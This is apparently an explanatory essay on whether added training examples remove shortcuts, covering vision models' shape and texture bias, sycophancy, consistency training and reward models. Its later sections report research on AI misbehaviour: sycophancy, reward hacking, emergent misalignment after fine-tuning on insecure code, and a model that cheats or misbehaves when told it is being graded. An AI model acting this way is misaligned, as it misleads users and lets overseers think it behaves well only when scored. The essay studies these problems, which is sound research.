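Li and colleagues report that methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on another. Simple arithmetic can explain part of this. Suppose a network adds up evidence in log-odds, where positive totals mean "city car". A cue that is right 95% of the time contributes ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.9, in one direction or the other. Let the car itself contribute 2. For a city car on a street beside a cow:

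| Network | Car | Background | Object | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both shortcuts | +2 | +2.9 | −2.9 | +2 | City (right) |
| Ignores the background | +2 | 0 | −2.9 | −0.9 | Country (wrong) |

The network gives the cow the same weight in both rows. Once it ignores the background, nothing offsets the cow, so the measured reliance on the object goes up. A network might also give the remaining shortcut more weight, which would make the effect larger. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) does not settle which happens. It describes the effect as puzzling and notes that there is no theory of when it occurs.

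The other test, ImageNet-W, concerns a shortcut that Li and colleagues discovered in ImageNet itself. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none of the carton photographs in the standard test set do. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test photograph, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

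The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points for the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, 12 points more than for the ordinary network. This suggests that weakening the network's use of texture strengthened its use of the watermark, but the evidence is mixed. ImageNet's test set has 50 photographs per class, so the 12-point difference is six photographs. On the whole test set, the watermark lowered this network's accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary one, and raised its average probability of "carton" by 4.9 points, compared with 7.6.

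Larger models were also affected, but less. CLIP, a family of models that learn from images paired with text, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons when the watermark was present. Li and colleagues found the same kind of watermarked photograph in a web collection used to train some of these models. Their remedy uses a separate augmentation for each shortcut, so someone has to know that the shortcut exists, but it does not need labels showing which images contain it.

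### Newer tests of shape and texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the test's images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture more space than shape. The textures also contain fragments of shape. People in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

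Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy a model kept. Smoothing an image removes texture, and shuffling small pieces of it destroys local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts. An older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after shuffling, compared with 76% for people. The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

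The shuffling was more severe than the smoothing, though. The researchers found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The results therefore show that the network is vulnerable to losing local shape, but they are weaker evidence that it depends little on texture.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise, even for people. When convolutional networks could choose among all of ImageNet's classes, they correctly named the shape in only about 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The usual procedure restricts the choice to a few classes, which makes the networks seem to recognise more than they do.

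Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate images and scores each by how high the correct class ranks among the network's guesses. On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no preference, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. Kim and colleagues then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in their training:

- Training on repainted images and similar shape-focused augmentation increased the preference for shape. The cue-conflict test did not show a statistically significant change, although this group had only three models.
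- Augmentations that mix two images or mask regions made networks better at using both shape and texture.
- Adversarial training, which uses tiny changes chosen to fool the network, greatly increased shape bias on the cue-conflict test. On the new test it did not make the network better at using either cue.

The new test is partly circular, because Kim and colleagues judge it partly by whether shape-focused training raises the score, which is one of the points in dispute. It also takes its shapes and textures from different classes, such as clocks and strawberries. It measures how well a network uses each cue alone, not which cue the network relies on when the two conflict.

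*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks recognise how an object's parts fit together. It uses a generative model to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one arrangement, for example, and an elephant in the other. A model is counted as correct only if it names both, so texture alone cannot help, and guessing succeeds less than 2% of the time. Training on repainted images and adversarial training both substantially raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score.

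### Augmentation, scale or language?

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the training images and achieved a higher shape bias than in any other model they tested, including much larger ones trained on images and text. Their method imitates the development of human sight. Images start out blurred, with low contrast and weak colour, and become clearer during training. They trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs, using three versions of the method that differed in strength.

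| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Mildest version | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Intermediate version | 0.83 | about 59% |
| Strongest version | 0.90 | Not the priority of this version |

Contrast had the largest effect. In a separate comparison, changing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while changing sharpness alone gave 0.41. Presenting the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order produced a lower shape bias, so the method is partly a curriculum and not just augmentation.

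Lu and colleagues also used a test in which the elements of a natural scene together form an abstract shape. The gain from repainted images was again small on this test.

| Model | Abstract shapes recognised |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, repainted images | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, strongest developmental version | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
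| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |

The last three are large models that handle both images and text, and the researchers had told them to look for the hidden shape. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so these scores do not describe current systems. They do show that scale and language training had not produced this ability by early 2025, and that a far smaller network gained more of it from a suitable change to its training images.

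On the rearranged pictures, by contrast, the kind of training made a large difference. Doshi and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size, one trained on labelled images and the other, SigLIP, trained to match images with text. Their ImageNet accuracy was similar, at 76.4% and 75.0%, but the first named both pictures in 23.6% of pairs, while SigLIP did so in 77.8%. The amount of training data might explain the gap, because models like SigLIP learn from much larger collections.

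Language is not essential either. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or text, succeeded on 61.1% of the pairs. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training shifted image classifiers markedly from texture towards shape, but the evidence comes from a cue-conflict test on small images.

Training methods also matter within one architecture. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy after fine shuffling, compared with 28% for one trained with older methods. The modern methods combined stronger augmentation, more regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting) and longer training, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from augmentation.

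## Changing language model behaviour with added examples

Training on repainted photographs helped image classifiers handle distortions they had never seen, but training on one kind of noise did not help them handle another. Similarly, some attempts to change language models' behaviour with added examples changed it only on inputs like those examples, while others had wider effects.

### Swapping gendered words

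An early target of data augmentation was gender stereotypes in coreference, the task of working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", "she" is the physician, but a system that associates secretaries with women may choose the secretary. In the 2018 paper *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that three systems scored 21.1 points higher on average when the correct answer fitted the stereotype.

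They then copied the training text, swapped masculine and feminine words in the copy, and trained on both versions. They also used word representations that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender associations. Together, the two changes removed the gap on their test sentences and barely affected ordinary coreference scores.

Swapping gendered words is data augmentation in the strict sense, and its effect depended on which words were swapped. In *It's All in the Name* (2019), Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues trained word representations on swapped text. This weakened the direct association between words such as "nurse" and "she", but stereotyped words still clustered by gender. Only the versions that also swapped first names reduced this clustering.

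### Sycophancy and invented professors

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, measured it in Google's PaLM models with 8 to 540 billion parameters. In one test, a user stated a view on politics, philosophy or language research and asked for the model's opinion. Larger models repeated the user's view more often, and so did models fine-tuned on examples of following instructions, which is called instruction tuning. In the smallest model, instruction tuning increased such answers by 26.0%.

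The other test used obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When asked whether such a sum was correct, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest almost always disagreed. They tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed the sum was correct. The models could identify the error, but the user's opinion had more influence on their answers.

Wei and colleagues augmented the training data with new examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the correct answer. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. The user, an invented professor with a random name, age and university, agreed or disagreed with each claim. In terms of the four-rule example, the truth of the claim is the intended feature and the professor's agreement is the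 shortcut. The data contain all four combinations of truth and agreement, so the AND and OR rules both fail.

They also discarded every claim that the model misclassified when no opinion was attached. If a model cannot classify a claim as true or false, it cannot use the intended feature, and the correct answers look random. A 62-billion-parameter model was almost always right on the sums with this step, but behaved erratically without it.

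The training also changed how models answered two kinds of question that were absent from the added data. The larger models became almost perfect at rejecting wrong sums that the user believed, although the added data contained no mathematics. Every added question had a correct answer, yet models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions without one. This reduction was modest, and in the smallest model it reversed well under half of the increase in repeated opinions that came from instruction tuning. The smallest model also got worse on the wrong sums and agreed with all of them.

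All the test sums were false, so a model that disagreed with every claim would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models could not reliably recognise them even when the prompt contained no user opinion. The training data did contain true claims, which makes blanket disagreement less likely but doesn't rule it out. The test prompts also had the same layout as the training prompts, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to others.

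### Training a model to ignore a cue

Those examples needed correct labels. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used the model's own answers instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. Choose the suggested answer at random.
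3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

This augmentation alters the input but keeps the label, which may be wrong. The choice in the second step is random, so the user's suggestion is sometimes correct, and a model that learned to reject every suggestion would do badly in training.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, on 10,000 such examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. The only cue in training was a suggested answer. They then tested nine cues on questions from other datasets. For most cues, the score measures how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue favoured it. For "Are you sure?" and for answer order, it measures how often the model changed its answer. They also trained a control model on its own answers to questions without cues. The figures are averages over eight training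 runs.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Model must explain a wrong answer presented as its own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
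| Black square marks the correct answers in examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| A bet's outcome conflicts with whether it was a good bet | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Irrelevant fact draws attention to a wrong answer | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of two answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Consistency training nearly eliminated the effect of the trained cue. It also reduced the average effect of the untrained cues by 16 points, compared with 5 for the control. The reduction was largest for "Are you sure?" and for examples with a wrong answer. There was no reduction for answer order, and Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no extra text to ignore.

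They also tested whether the model would answer the same question consistently when its wording changed. The model did not improve at this, even though a change of wording is as irrelevant to the answer as a user's guess. It had apparently learned to disregard several kinds of misleading text, but not irrelevant features in general.

The variety of the added examples mattered more than their number. The main experiment, which used 64 wordings of the cue and a negated version, inserted at different places in the prompt, reduced the effect of untrained cues by 37%, compared with 20% when the training data used a single wording. With only 2,000 added examples among 100,000, the reduction was still 34%. Qin and colleagues had similarly found that models needed to see many distinct sentence structures before they applied the correct grammatical rule to new ones.

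Training against misleading suggestions also made the model somewhat worse at following an unusual but legitimate instruction. Its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistake.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method made the models less likely to choose a wrong answer suggested by the user, without lowering their accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion. Fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo usually gave worse results. A model's own answers match its current abilities, whereas answers from a weaker model can teach it to perform worse.

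They compared this with a method that trains the model's internal activations instead of its answers. For each question, the loss is the average of

‖activation with the cue − original model's activation without the cue‖²

over all layers and over the words at the end of the prompt that both versions share. An experiment without training had suggested that this could work. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, the researchers replaced the activations for a prompt with a cue by those for the same prompt without it. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%.

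Activation training reduced sycophancy about as much as training on answers. It uses altered prompts but no target answers, so it is closer to the invariance penalty that Moskalev and colleagues tested on digits than to data augmentation. Unlike that penalty, it did not lower accuracy, probably because its target, the original activations, is fixed. A model that responded less to every input would move away from those activations and increase the loss.

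Irpan and colleagues tested sycophancy on new questions with the same kind of cue as in training, so their results do not show whether either method helps with other kinds of cue. They also describe the user as preferring a wrong answer in both training and testing. If the user's preferred answer was always wrong, a model could do well by avoiding whatever the user suggested.

### Reward models trained on edited answers

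Sycophancy can come from the scores a model receives in reinforcement learning. These scores often come from a reward model, which learns to score answers by training on pairs labelled to show which is better. If the better answer is usually longer, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model may then learn to write long answers.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to prevent this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The original and the rewrite become a new training pair, so this is counterfactual augmentation in the strict sense. Incomplete edits can teach a model to ignore whatever the editors left unchanged, and Crome reduces that risk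 because its edits cover several qualities.

The edits can still change irrelevant features. For instance, a clearer explanation is often longer. If the clearer answer is also longer in most of the new pairs, they reinforce the preference for length that they were meant to correct. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training on edits can identify the relevant qualities even when there are very many irrelevant features. But the proof assumes that changing a relevant quality never changes an irrelevant feature, and this assumption fails when making an explanation clearer also makes it longer.

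They therefore add neutral pairs. They take two answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label the result a tie. Neither answer is any use for the new question, but one may still be longer, so a reward model that favours length gives them different scores and incurs a loss. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

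It is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Even with these ties, a reward model could learn to ignore length only when both answers are off-topic and still favour longer answers otherwise. Checking for this requires testing the model on answers that address the question.

The table shows how often reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT ranked the better answer first on RewardBench, a standard test. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that adds comparisons unrelated to the question.

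| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues made five more comparisons using other models or another type of reward model. Crome had the higher average in all five but scored about 1 to 2 points below RRM on ordinary chat.

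They also tested the reward models on inputs altered in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of them. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower on the altered inputs than on the RewardBench originals, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Crome led by about 5.7 points on the altered inputs and 5.3 on the originals. Most of its lead on the altered inputs therefore comes from being more accurate overall, and only a little from being more resistant to irrelevant changes.

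Every version of Crome that included neutral pairs did better than edits alone, so the neutral pairs contributed to the gains. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. On the altered inputs, the best version used a different kind of tie, in which a language model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. These ties cover answers that address the question, which the ties with unrelated questions leave out.

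The improvement also affected which answers a language model would give. When each reward model picked the best of 32 candidate answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, and judged the rest ties.

### The same answers in a different context

Other researchers have kept the training answers and changed the text around them. These experiments are only analogous to augmentation, because they add no examples that cover new cases. They show that the same answers can have different effects on behaviour depending on the surrounding text.

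Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. It did not do this when the user had asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class.

Later in 2025, two papers from different groups, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed a method based on the same effect. The training prompts include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and the prompts used after training omit that instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to the prompts. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals.

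Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues used the method on code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. They added explicit requests for such code to the training prompts. In this and three other settings, models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skill. Instructions that produced the behaviour more reliably before training were also better at preventing models from learning it.

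Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change its general behaviour. Spanish answers without an instruction are evidence for the rule "always answer in Spanish". When the prompt includes the instruction, the same answers also fit "answer in Spanish when asked to", a rule the model already follows. The data then do not determine what the model should do without the instruction, so it falls back on its existing preference for English.

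Earlier training documents can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical statements of cheese preferences. One copy had first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first copy became more pro-American on policy questions, while the second came to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. The documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value, since including both in the training data was not enough.

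Correct answers can also teach an unwanted tendency. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues studied reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They prompted a model to hack, discarded every response that did so, and fine-tuned it on the honest ones without the hacking prompt. The model then hacked more often than before, even on new tasks of the same kind. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning in the training responses, which discussed hacking more than usual even though it ended in honest solutions.

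Consistency training uses the same operation for the opposite purpose. As Irpan and colleagues point out, it generates answers under a prompt that brings out good behaviour and trains the model to give those answers under a worse prompt. In both cases, something from the original context carries over with the answers, and checking only the answers would not show whether what carries over is desirable.

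### Varied training and reward-seeking

Adding tasks to reinforcement learning is only analogous to augmentation, because the model produces the answers it learns from. In both cases, the question is how widely the effects spread.

Some added examples have changed behaviour well beyond what they covered. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a model whose reinforcement learning included a small share of realistic conversations designed to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health.

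Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a more limited effect when they trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model from this August 2026 experiment cheated on many other graded tasks but did no worse than an ordinary version on alignment tests that did not involve grading. It did misbehave on those tests when it was told in the prompt that a grader would score its answer. The model had learned something broader than how to cheat on particular tasks, but its behaviour still depended on a cue that it was being graded.

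One possible explanation for such behaviour is reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever earns a high score instead of trying to do the task. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because models can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They give the example of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on that side.

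To separate the two aims, Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to teach a model that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and found that later versions followed the grader more. The effect may not be general, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate it with the open model Olmo 3.

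*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a theory of how such tendencies could spread. In a simulation, a small learner chose among a fixed set of actions. The reward depended on an action's quality, which was correlated with a separate trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, even though the reward function did not change.

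The underlying idea is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If training makes each type of answer more common in proportion to its average reward, then

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers sound confident, and that 70% of the confident answers and 50% of the others are correct. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, the average reward is 0.58 and the covariance between confidence and reward is 0.048. One round of training raises the share of confident answers by 0.048 ÷ 0.58, from 40% to about 48%, even though the reward is not based on tone.

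Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

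A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates divided equally among several environments, and each update multiplies by 1.01 the weight of any strategy that succeeds in that update's environment. A specialised strategy works in only one environment, while a general strategy works in all of them but starts with one thousandth of the specialised strategy's weight.

| Environments | Final weight of a specialised strategy | Final weight of the general strategy |
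|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 21,000 | 21 |
| 2 | 145 | 21 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 21 |

The specialised strategy stays dominant with one or two environments because it started out more common, but with four or more it gets too few updates to remain so. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at first.

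A strategy that works in many environments need not be harmful. Careful reasoning is one example, and the broad benefits of the OpenAI training may have come from traits that were useful throughout. But variety cannot eliminate reward-seeking the way it eliminates a shortcut that fails in some environments. A model that aims at reward will do whatever a new task rewards, so even a perfectly scored counterexample puts no training pressure on that aim.

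## Explanations compared across the cases

Reward-seeking is only one reason added examples can fail to instil the intended preference. The table compares the main experiments on the three tests of success: accuracy on inputs of the same kind as the added examples, out-of-distribution accuracy, and evidence from an intervention inside the model.

| Added in training | What improved | What did not | Tests met |
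|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences with only one of two features | Accuracy on the kind of sequence added | Use of the hardest intended feature, if only shortcut-only sequences were plentiful | Same kind |
| About 400 inference pairs with subject and object swapped | Swapped sentences, relative clauses, prepositional phrases | Most passives | Same kind; out-of-distribution in part |
| Copied statements with centre-embedded clauses | Forming questions by the correct rule | Stability, when mixed with other statements | Out-of-distribution |
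| Recombined fragments of commands | New uses of "jump" and "around right" | Queries about academic papers | Out-of-distribution, on artificial commands |
| Label-changing edits to film reviews | Edited reviews; Amazon, Twitter and Yelp reviews | BERT's accuracy on unedited film reviews | Same kind; out-of-distribution |
| Label-changing edits to inference pairs | Edited pairs | MNLI, compared with ordinary data; the negation test | Same kind |
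| Shifted and cropped photographs | Accuracy; stable answers on typical photographs | Stable answers on unusual photographs | Same kind |
| Rotated digits | Consistent answers on new digits | Clothing; an angle withheld from one digit | Same kind |
| Photographs with one type of noise | Photographs with that noise | Photographs with another type | Same kind |
| Repainted photographs | Use of shape; most untrained distortions | Blurred images; recognising how parts fit together | Same kind; out-of-distribution |
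| Claims with a professor's irrelevant opinion | Rejecting wrong sums | The smallest model | Out-of-distribution in part |
| Questions with a misleading suggestion | Resistance to suggestions and several other cues | Answer order; changes of wording | Same kind; out-of-distribution in part |

None of these experiments used an intervention to show that a model had come to rely internally on the intended feature, so the explanations mainly have to account for how the models behave.

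### Rules that still fit the data

The simplest explanation is that the added examples leave several rules consistent with the training set. It predicts that shortcut-only sequences alone would not teach the hardest feature in the experiment by Jha and colleagues. It also fits BERT's failure on passives, since the swapped pairs that Min and colleagues added were still consistent with a rule about word order.

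Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested what networks do with ambiguous data of this kind. They used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, an item of clothing, a house number and a photograph. All four predicted the label in training, but only one did in each test set. Across five repetitions with 32 models each, ordinary networks used only the handwritten digit and never beat chance on the other three tests. Popular regularisation methods made no difference.

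Ambiguity explains why the networks could ignore three quarters of each collage, but not why they all relied on the digit. It also doesn't predict some successes. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, Lovering and colleagues' network learned the intended rule from shortcut-only examples, although the AND rule fitted the data just as well. In the earlier number experiment, by contrast, the network kept using the AND rule even though ten intended-only sequences contradicted it.

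### Features that are learned first

A second explanation is the order in which a network learns features. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Starvation* that a feature learned early can remove the training signal the network needs to learn the others.

The mechanism depends on the usual classification loss, cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no label, let m measure how strongly the network favours the correct answer, with m = 0 meaning that it is undecided. Then

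loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), and strength of the training signal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^m).

The signal is 0.5 when m = 0, about 0.12 when m = 2 and about 0.007 when m = 5. If grass alone brings a cow photograph to m = 5, that photograph then changes the weights about 75 times less than it did at the start. This reduction applies equally to the weights that could detect the cow and those that detect grass.

Pezeshki and colleagues first demonstrate the effect on two curved, interlocking groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift let a straight line just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several kinds of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

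*Gradient Starvation* formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, when two features of unequal strength are coupled in training.

One test of the explanation used images of coloured handwritten digits. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network using shape perfectly would score 75%. An ordinary network scored 23.7%. Adding a penalty on the square of the network's output, which discourages very confident answers, raised the score to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% scored by a network trained on grey images.

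The data were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the training signal. The penalised network still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only misleading colour, both networks scored 9.4%. But the penalised network made less confident predictions from colour, so shape could outweigh it when both were present. The researchers tuned the method using the test environment, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the method's practical value.

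Starvation predicts that counterexamples should help, because the shortcut gives them a high loss, which restores the signal. They should help less when the intended feature is slow to learn, since the network may first fit a few exceptions in some quicker way. The number experiments match both predictions. Starvation does little to explain why invariance failed to carry over from rotated digits to clothing, since no competing shortcut accounts for that failure.

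### Predictive features and available features

In this theory, a feature's strength combines two properties that *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use it, which is close to what Lovering and colleagues measured as extractability.

The experiments used artificial data with an intended feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more predictive. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size in the input. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on a correlated feature can be correct. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the intended feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper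 networks were more biased toward the shortcut, while linear ones had little bias.

An approximate theory for a wide network with one hidden layer gives a condition for this. Let μ be the distance of a feature's class averages from zero, in standard deviations, and a its amplification. The theory predicts a preference for the more available feature when

a × μ for that feature > a × μ for the other.

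A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85% to μ = 1.04, so the model should rely more on the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. The calculation gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the theory's measure of sensitivity, so it could be very small near the threshold.

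The distinction between a feature's predictivity and its availability also held for photographs of birds on land or water. A network relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all made the background less available, and all improved bird recognition when the background was misleading.

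*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) puts both properties into one condition. In its model, a network learns the shortcut faster at the start of training when

shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > intended strength,

where α is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Suppose the shortcut is three times as strong as the intended feature. At α = 0.95 the left side is 2.7 times the intended strength, so the shortcut comes first. Counterexamples that lower α to 0.6 reduce it to 0.6 times, and the order reverses. If the shortcut is 20 times as strong, the same counterexamples leave it at 4 times. Counterexamples reduce how predictive the shortcut is, and a large enough difference in availability can outweigh that.

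### Invariance near the training inputs

The image experiments suggest a different limit, that a model learns to ignore a change only on inputs that resemble its training examples. This predicts the failures on unusual photographs, rotated clothing and unfamiliar noise. It also predicts that adding more angles to the training data helps a model handle an angle withheld from it, as Perin and Deny found.

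This explanation is partly a special case of ambiguity, because pictures of digits do not determine what a network should do with a rotated shoe. It also claims that the network's response depends on similarity to training images rather than on a general rule about rotation.

Several successes in the table count against the similarity explanation. Training on repainted photographs helped models handle distortions absent from training, and training on claims about film reviews and other texts helped models reject wrong sums. A pretrained model may represent a false claim about a review and a false sum as similar, even though the words differ, but without an independent measure of similarity the explanation could fit any result. Azulay and Weiss had such a measure for photographs, the distance to the nearest training images, but the language experiments did not.

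### Edits that miss or add something

Faults in the added examples best explain the mixed results of label-changing edits. They account for the poor result on the negation test in Huang and colleagues' study and for the gains when Joshi and He increased the variety of edits. They also fit the better results for film reviews, which probably need fewer kinds of edit.

By the same reasoning, question answering should be harder, because there are many ways to change a question. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) gives this as the reason to generate a broad range of edits. Howard and colleagues' results with looser rewrites of film reviews also support this reasoning.

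The explanation does not apply to the images or the number sequences. A program rotated the digits by exactly 90 degrees and wrote number sequences with exactly the intended features, but training on these examples still failed to teach the general rule, so accurate examples are evidently not enough.

### Augmentation as a change in how easy features are

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, propose that a mirror flip mainly changes which features are easy to learn, whereas designers usually describe it as a way to teach a model that direction does not matter. If most cows in a training set face right, a network may learn what right-facing cows look like and memorise the few that face left. Adding a mirrored copy of every photograph makes both views common enough to learn. The network can then recognise cows facing either way without learning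 to treat mirrored images alike in general.

Their mathematical model divides each input into patches. One patch contains a valid feature, such as a left-facing or right-facing cow, which has length 1. Another contains random noise of length σ that is unique to that example. The network applies the same filters to every patch, and each filter responds weakly to small matches and much more strongly to larger ones. An exponent q, at least 3, sets how steep this increase is. Training then becomes a race:

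1. The filters start with small random weights, so they match every feature and every noise pattern slightly.
2. A filter's response to a valid feature grows in proportion to the share of examples that contain it. Learning a feature with share ρ takes time proportional to 1/ρ.
3. A filter can also memorise one example by matching its noise. With n examples, this takes time proportional to n/σ^q, which is shorter when the noise is stronger.
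4. The network learns the feature before memorising its examples if, leaving out constants, n × ρ > σ^q. The number of examples with the feature has to exceed a threshold set by the noise.
5. Once the network has memorised an example, its loss is low and it contributes little further training signal, as in gradient starvation.

Suppose there are 10,000 photographs, 1% of the cows face left, σ = 5 and q = 3. Only 100 photographs show left-facing cows, which is below the threshold of 5³ = 125, so the network memorises them. After flipping, the training set has 10,000 photographs of each view, and the network learns both.

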